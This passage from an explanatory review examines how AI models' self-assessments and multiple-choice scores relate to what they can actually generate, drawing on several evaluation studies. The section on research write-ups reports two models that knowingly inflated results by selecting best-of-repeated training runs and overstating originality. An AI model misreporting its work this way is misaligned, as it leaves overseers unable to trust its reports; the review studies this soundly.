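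The frequency of such reports depended mostly on the model. In a wider comparison of fourteen models on the English words, Gemma-3-27B reported the state 4 times and Mistral-7B 1,468 times. The number of words a model failed to name but could recognise ranged only from 132 to 521.

The result is less damaging because recognition is an imperfect measure of what the models had stored. When given a first letter, the models also produced nearly half of the English words they hadn't recognised. Even if a model had reported the state for exactly the words it could produce from a first letter, the odds ratio would have been only about 1.75. The interval narrowly excludes a perfect report of this kind, but it doesn't exclude a partly accurate one.

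Xia and colleagues also compared ways of predicting whether a model would name a word at all. Asking the model for a rating from 0 to 100 worked no better than chance. Signals computed from the model did better, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.84. The best two were how much the model's answers varied over 20 attempts and the probability it gave to its own answer being correct. Both can be measured only after the model has answered, so they can't replace a prediction made beforehand.

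The models were also rating their confidence that they could pick the word from four options, rather than name it. They could pick most of the words they failed to name, so a high rating could be accurate and still fail to predict naming. But when Xia and colleagues put the same question as a yes-or-no choice, the probability of "Yes" predicted naming better than chance. The models' probabilities therefore contained some information that was missing from their stated ratings.

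These signals don't demonstrate self-knowledge either. One of them came from a probe of the model's internal activity, but the average failure rate of the other five models on the same word predicted failure better than any such probe. A probe may only detect that the word is hard, but it can still help a developer decide when to distrust an answer.

### Research write-ups that overstate the results

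A model that reports on its finished research is also assessing its own performance, usually without giving a probability. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had to invent a method for training language models. The test compared their methods with a recent one by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved at most 15% of the human method's improvement after adjusting for its slower training, and Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

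Both write-ups suggested better results. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a useless method look good if one reports only the best run. For example, if scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs is typically about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also described their methods as more original than they were.

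The models' reasoning showed that they recognised that the repeated runs would inflate their scores, so this wasn't simply overconfidence. Fable 5 described its runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Epoch's researchers had to check the results themselves. Owen and Bye leave open whether the models were cheating, confused or behaving incoherently, and two models on one task can't show how common the problem is. But if a model has correctly judged that a result is inflated and still presents it as an improvement, training it to make better predictions won't necessarily make its reports more accurate.

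## What does a score on judgment tests say about what a model can produce?

Models tend to overestimate their own success, so people mostly learn what a model can do from *capability reports*, the claims that developers and evaluators publish. Many of these claims are based on multiple-choice tests, which are easy to score. A multiple-choice question is a judgment task, because the right answer is among the options and the model only has to pick it.

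Generation accuracy depends on the judgment score through a weighted average. If J is the share of items that a model judges correctly, then:

generation accuracy = J × (success rate on correctly judged items) + (1 − J) × (success rate on misjudged items)

A judgment test measures only J, the share of items a model judges correctly. Suppose J is 80%. A model that generates correct answers for 70% of the items it judges correctly and 40% of the items it misjudges gets 64% right overall. With rates of 30% and 0% it would get 24% right, and with 100% and 70% it would get 94%. The conditional difference, the gap between the two rates, is 30 points in all three cases, so a reader who knows both J and this difference still can't work out how often the model generates correct answers. J also doesn't show which items the model will fail.

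Using another model's two success rates doesn't solve the problem. *LongAudioSpan* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula in a test of how well models understand long recordings. Gemini 2.5 Pro's open answers averaged 51.1 out of 100 on questions where it had picked the right option and 25.1 on the others. Gemini 3 Flash picked the right option 66.2% of the time. Combining that figure with Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates predicts that Gemini 3 Flash's open answers would average 42.3, but they averaged 54.4.

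### Correlated across models, unrelated within them

Some studies find that judging and generating are strongly correlated, and others find them almost independent. Both findings can be true. Suppose three models each judge and answer 100 items.

| Model | Judged correctly | Answered correctly | Both right | Only the judgment right | Only the generation right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
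| D | 60 | 40 | 24 | 36 | 16 | 24 |
| E | 75 | 60 | 45 | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| F | 90 | 80 | 72 | 18 | 8 | 2 |

Judging accuracy rises by 15 points from each model to the next and answering accuracy rises by 20, so the correlation across the three models is exactly 1. Within each model, however, judging an item correctly doesn't predict answering it correctly. Model D correctly answers 40% of the items it judged correctly and 40% of those it misjudged. Both rates are 60% for Model E and 80% for Model F.

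Greater size and better training can improve both judgment and generation, which is enough to make the two correlate across models. *Do Before You Judge* found in the same data that better generators were better judges, but that most partial correlations within a model were below 0.3.

Pooling the three models' results would hide the distinction. Across all 300 results, the answer is correct in 63% of cases where the verdict is correct and 52% of cases where the verdict is wrong. This looks like a conditional difference of 11 points, although no individual model has one.

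### Ranking models by how well they judge

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, ranked 15 models as generators and as judges. A model's rank as a generator depended on how often GPT-4o preferred its responses to user requests over those of an older GPT-4 model. Its rank as a judge depended on how often it agreed with GPT-4o about which of two responses was better. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when they are identical, was 0.84 for the requests in AlpacaEval, many of them open-ended, and 0.97 for the more technical ones in Arena-Hard. It was 0.94 on a third, more varied set.

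These correlations depend on how Liu and colleagues selected the comparisons. They dropped every pair of responses for which swapping the order changed GPT-4o's judgment, which removed 58% of the pairs from AlpacaEval and 51% from Arena-Hard. Without this step, the correlations were lower, at 0.74 and 0.79. They were also generally lower when a weaker model replaced GPT-4o. Because both rankings used GPT-4o's judgments as the standard, a model with similar preferences would do well in both, whether or not those preferences reflect quality.

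Liu and colleagues then built AlignEval, a benchmark that ranks models by their judgments alone. They compared its ranking of 23 models with that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' responses. The correlation was 0.856 when GPT-4o supplied the correct verdicts and 0.885 when Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. IFEval, a generation test in which a program checks whether responses follow precise instructions, reached 0.919 by itself. Averaging the two tests' ranks raised the correlation to 0.946 with either model's verdicts, so AlignEval added little to a generation test that already matched Chatbot Arena's ranking more closely.

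The 23 models also vary widely in ability, from Gemma-2-2B to Gemini 2.0 Flash. Among the ten that Chatbot Arena ranks highest, the published scores give correlations of only 0.36 with GPT-4o's verdicts and 0.47 with Claude's. Ten models are too few for a precise figure, but the correlation would be expected to drop when the models are close in ability. Qwen-2.5-72B, for example, came third in both versions of AlignEval and tenth in the Arena ranking.

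*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) made a similar comparison using problems with objectively right answers. GPT-4o tried each problem several times, and the researchers kept the problems it solved in only some attempts. This gave 350 pairs of solutions, each with one right and one wrong. GPT-4o and other models then had to pick the right solution, with each pair shown in both orders. Four of these judges, including GPT-4o, also tried to solve the problems.

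| Model | All problems: judging / solving | Mathematics: judging / solving | Coding: judging / solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% / 55% | 75% / 59% | 60% / 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% / 65% | 66% / 61% | 64% / 88% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% / 58% | 70% / 63% | 50% / 67% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47% / 40% | 64% / 38% | 26% / 64% |

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues describe judging and solving as highly correlated but give no coefficient. The overall scores in their table give a correlation of 0.99, though with only four models the true value could be as low as 0.5. The close match also depends on the mix of subjects. All four models judged mathematics better than they solved it, but they solved coding problems better than they judged them, by 14 to 38 points. Coding supplied only 42 of the 350 pairs, so these gaps hardly affected the overall scores. The researchers also prompted the judges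 to write their own answer first, which makes solving part of judging. Like AlignEval, the comparison uses averages, so it doesn't show whether the problems a model judged correctly were the ones it could solve.

### The same questions with and without options

Removing the options from a multiple-choice test shows how much its score overstates what a model can generate. Multiple choice became common partly because open answers used to be hard to grade automatically. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, propose having a second model compare the open answer with a reference answer. They tested this on hard mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, had answered in its own words. The model also took two judgment tests. In one, it picked an option from a list. In the other, it judged each option separately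 and passed only if it approved the right one and rejected all the others.

Three newer studies also pair the two formats. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots with web search about the day's BBC reports and collected 850 pairs of responses. Huang and colleagues tested five Gemini and Qwen models on recordings lasting from ten minutes to over two hours. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, had doctors grade seven systems, including Claude Fable 5 and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, on difficult patient cases. Six of the cases appeared in both formats.

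| Test | Judgment score | Generation score | Generation if the judgment was right | Generation if the judgment was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, picking an option (Chandak and colleagues) | about 76% | about 52% | about 62% | about 21% |
| Mathematics, judging each option (Chandak and colleagues) | about 50% | about 52% | about 73% | about 31% |
| News (Suzgun and colleagues) | 87% | 71% | 66–81% | 0–100% |
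| Long recordings (Huang and colleagues) | 69% | 48 out of 100 | 54 out of 100 | 34 out of 100 |
| Patient cases (Sharma and colleagues) | 19% | 29% | 25% | 29% |

The conditional rates for mathematics are reconstructed from published averages and agreement statistics. For news, the two averages give only ranges, which are consistent with the chatbots being able to answer all of the questions on which they had picked a wrong option, or none of them.

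In mathematics, judging each option separately gave a score of 50%, close to the 52% for generation. But the two outcomes differed on nearly three problems in ten, so the judgment score was a less reliable guide to individual problems.

Chandak and colleagues use Scott's π, a statistic similar to Cohen's kappa, to measure agreement. It was 0.26 for picking an option, 0.43 for judging each option and at least 0.97 for answer matching, even with a matching model of only 1.7 billion parameters. These figures exaggerate the weakness of multiple choice in two ways. First, π, like kappa, falls when two averages differ, and by the reconstruction above the conditional difference was about as large for picking an option (41 points) as for judging each one (43). Second, answer matching grades the response whose correctness is in question, while a multiple-choice test requires a new response, and even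 two open answers to the same problem would sometimes differ. The results do show that automatic grading of open answers works well when the grader has the right answer. DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, reached 0.98 with the reference answer and 0.72 without it.

The options can also reveal the answer without the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right answer from the options alone. It succeeded 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options gives 10%, and 83% of the time on a version of TruthfulQA with two options. This doesn't prove that ordinary models take such shortcuts when they can see the question, but a high score doesn't rule it out. Other models may choose what *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) describes as the least incorrect option.

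For some questions, the options supply the information the model is missing. One item in LongAudioSpan asks when the first customer testimonial begins in a ten-minute recording. All five models chose the correct time, 08:12, from four options, but none of them gave it when asked without options. Two quoted the testimonial's opening words but gave the wrong time for them. Over the whole test, every model's open-ended answers scored higher on average, by 14 to 26 points, on questions where it had chosen the correct option than on those where it hadn't, so the association isn't a result of pooling the models.

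On the patient cases, passing the multiple-choice version didn't predict passing the open one. Of the 42 comparisons, the systems passed both versions in 2, only the multiple-choice version in 6, only the open version in 10 and neither in 24. Six of the ten open-only passes come from a single case about the cervical spine. Without that case, the systems passed the open version 14% of the time whether or not they had passed the multiple-choice one. The doctors also failed any correct choice that rested on faulty reasoning, which made the multiple-choice version stricter than usual. Six cases are far too few to estimate how consistent the systems are across the two versions of a case, but they do show that a system can fail the multiple-choice version and pass the open one.

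### Which uses of a judgment score survive

Judgment tests can still rank models roughly if the models are of a similar kind and differ clearly in ability. The six news chatbots ranked in the same order in both formats. But in LongAudioSpan, where multiple-choice scores ranged only from 62% to 75%, Gemini 3 Flash came fourth of five with options and first without them. Chandak and colleagues also found that several models changed rank. Gemma-3 27B, for example, fell considerably on MMLU-Pro when it had to answer without options.

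A ranking also stops being useful once developers train for the test. Liu and colleagues warn that training a model to judge responses could raise its AlignEval ranking without making its own responses much better.

A high score on a judgment test doesn't guarantee that a model can produce correct answers. Chandak and colleagues tested models on 126 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, that people had judged answerable without options. Accuracy fell by more than 20% without the options, and the best models reached only 60%. Such drops vary too much for a standard correction. In the news test, they ranged from 11% for Gemini 3 Pro to 22% for GPT-4o mini.

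Low scores are equally unreliable as evidence that a model lacks an ability, which matters most if the ability is dangerous. In LongAudioSpan, Huang and colleagues counted an open-ended answer as passing if it scored at least 80 out of 100 and as failing if it scored 20 or less. Excluding scores in between, the models passed 29% of the questions on which they had picked a wrong multiple-choice option. A wrong choice can even be a slip. GPT-5 selected the Ministry of External Affairs when asked which part of the Indian government houses the country's foreign intelligence service, then explained that the correct answer was the Cabinet Secretariat, another of the options.

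Scores also don't carry over to a compressed or retrained version of a model. When Wen and colleagues pruned Qwen3-8B, it lost on average about 21% of the accuracy it could lose on open answers but only 5% in multiple choice. A developer who repeated only the multiple-choice test would have seen little change in J, while the success rate on correctly judged items fell. Retraining can also improve one ability without the other, as the self-verification experiments showed.

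### What a report should publish

The most useful addition to a judgment score is a test that asks a random sample of the same items as open questions. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) asks each of its 296 questions in both formats, and people scored the open answers to a fifth of them.

Such a sample can show that the judgment test was hardly needed. Suppose a model judges 80% of 5,000 items correctly, and researchers then have it answer a random 400 of them. It correctly answers 70% of the items it judged correctly and 40% of those it misjudged, or 64% overall. The 400 answers alone estimate its generation accuracy to within 4.7 points (a 95% interval). Adding all 5,000 judgments narrows this only to 4.6 points. Unless item-level consistency is much stronger than in this example, a developer who wants to know what a model can produce would learn more by spending the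 money on more open answers.

Many multiple-choice questions, such as "Which of the following is correct?", make no sense without their options. Chandak and colleagues removed more than half of their questions because they were too vague or had several right answers, and the remainder leaned towards science and mathematics. Researchers should therefore report which questions they dropped. Reference answers also don't suit tasks such as translation or summarising, which have too many good answers to list.

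For the paired items, the report should give the counts of the four outcomes for each model and subject. Overall scores can hide differences between subjects, as in JudgeBench, where the gaps in coding and mathematics run in opposite directions. If open answers can be partly right, the report should also state the pass mark. Huang and colleagues set aside about 39% of the results because the open answer was neither clearly good nor clearly bad, and a different threshold would assign many of these to one of the four outcomes.

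Researchers should report response bias separately. For yes-or-no verdicts, this means reporting the share of right candidates the model approved and the share of wrong ones it approved. For multiple choice, it means reporting how often the model picked each position and how often reordering the options changed its choice.

The model should also attempt both tasks several times, because single attempts can make judging and generating look less closely related than they are. The report should give both the success rate over all attempts and the share of items with at least one success. The second measure is better evidence about whether the model can produce the answer at all.

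Open answers also require checking the grader, though this is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Suzgun and colleagues had three models grade every open answer in the news test. All three agreed on 94.7% of the answers, and the choice of grader changed the overall score by less than one percentage point, while the two formats differed by 16 or 17 points.
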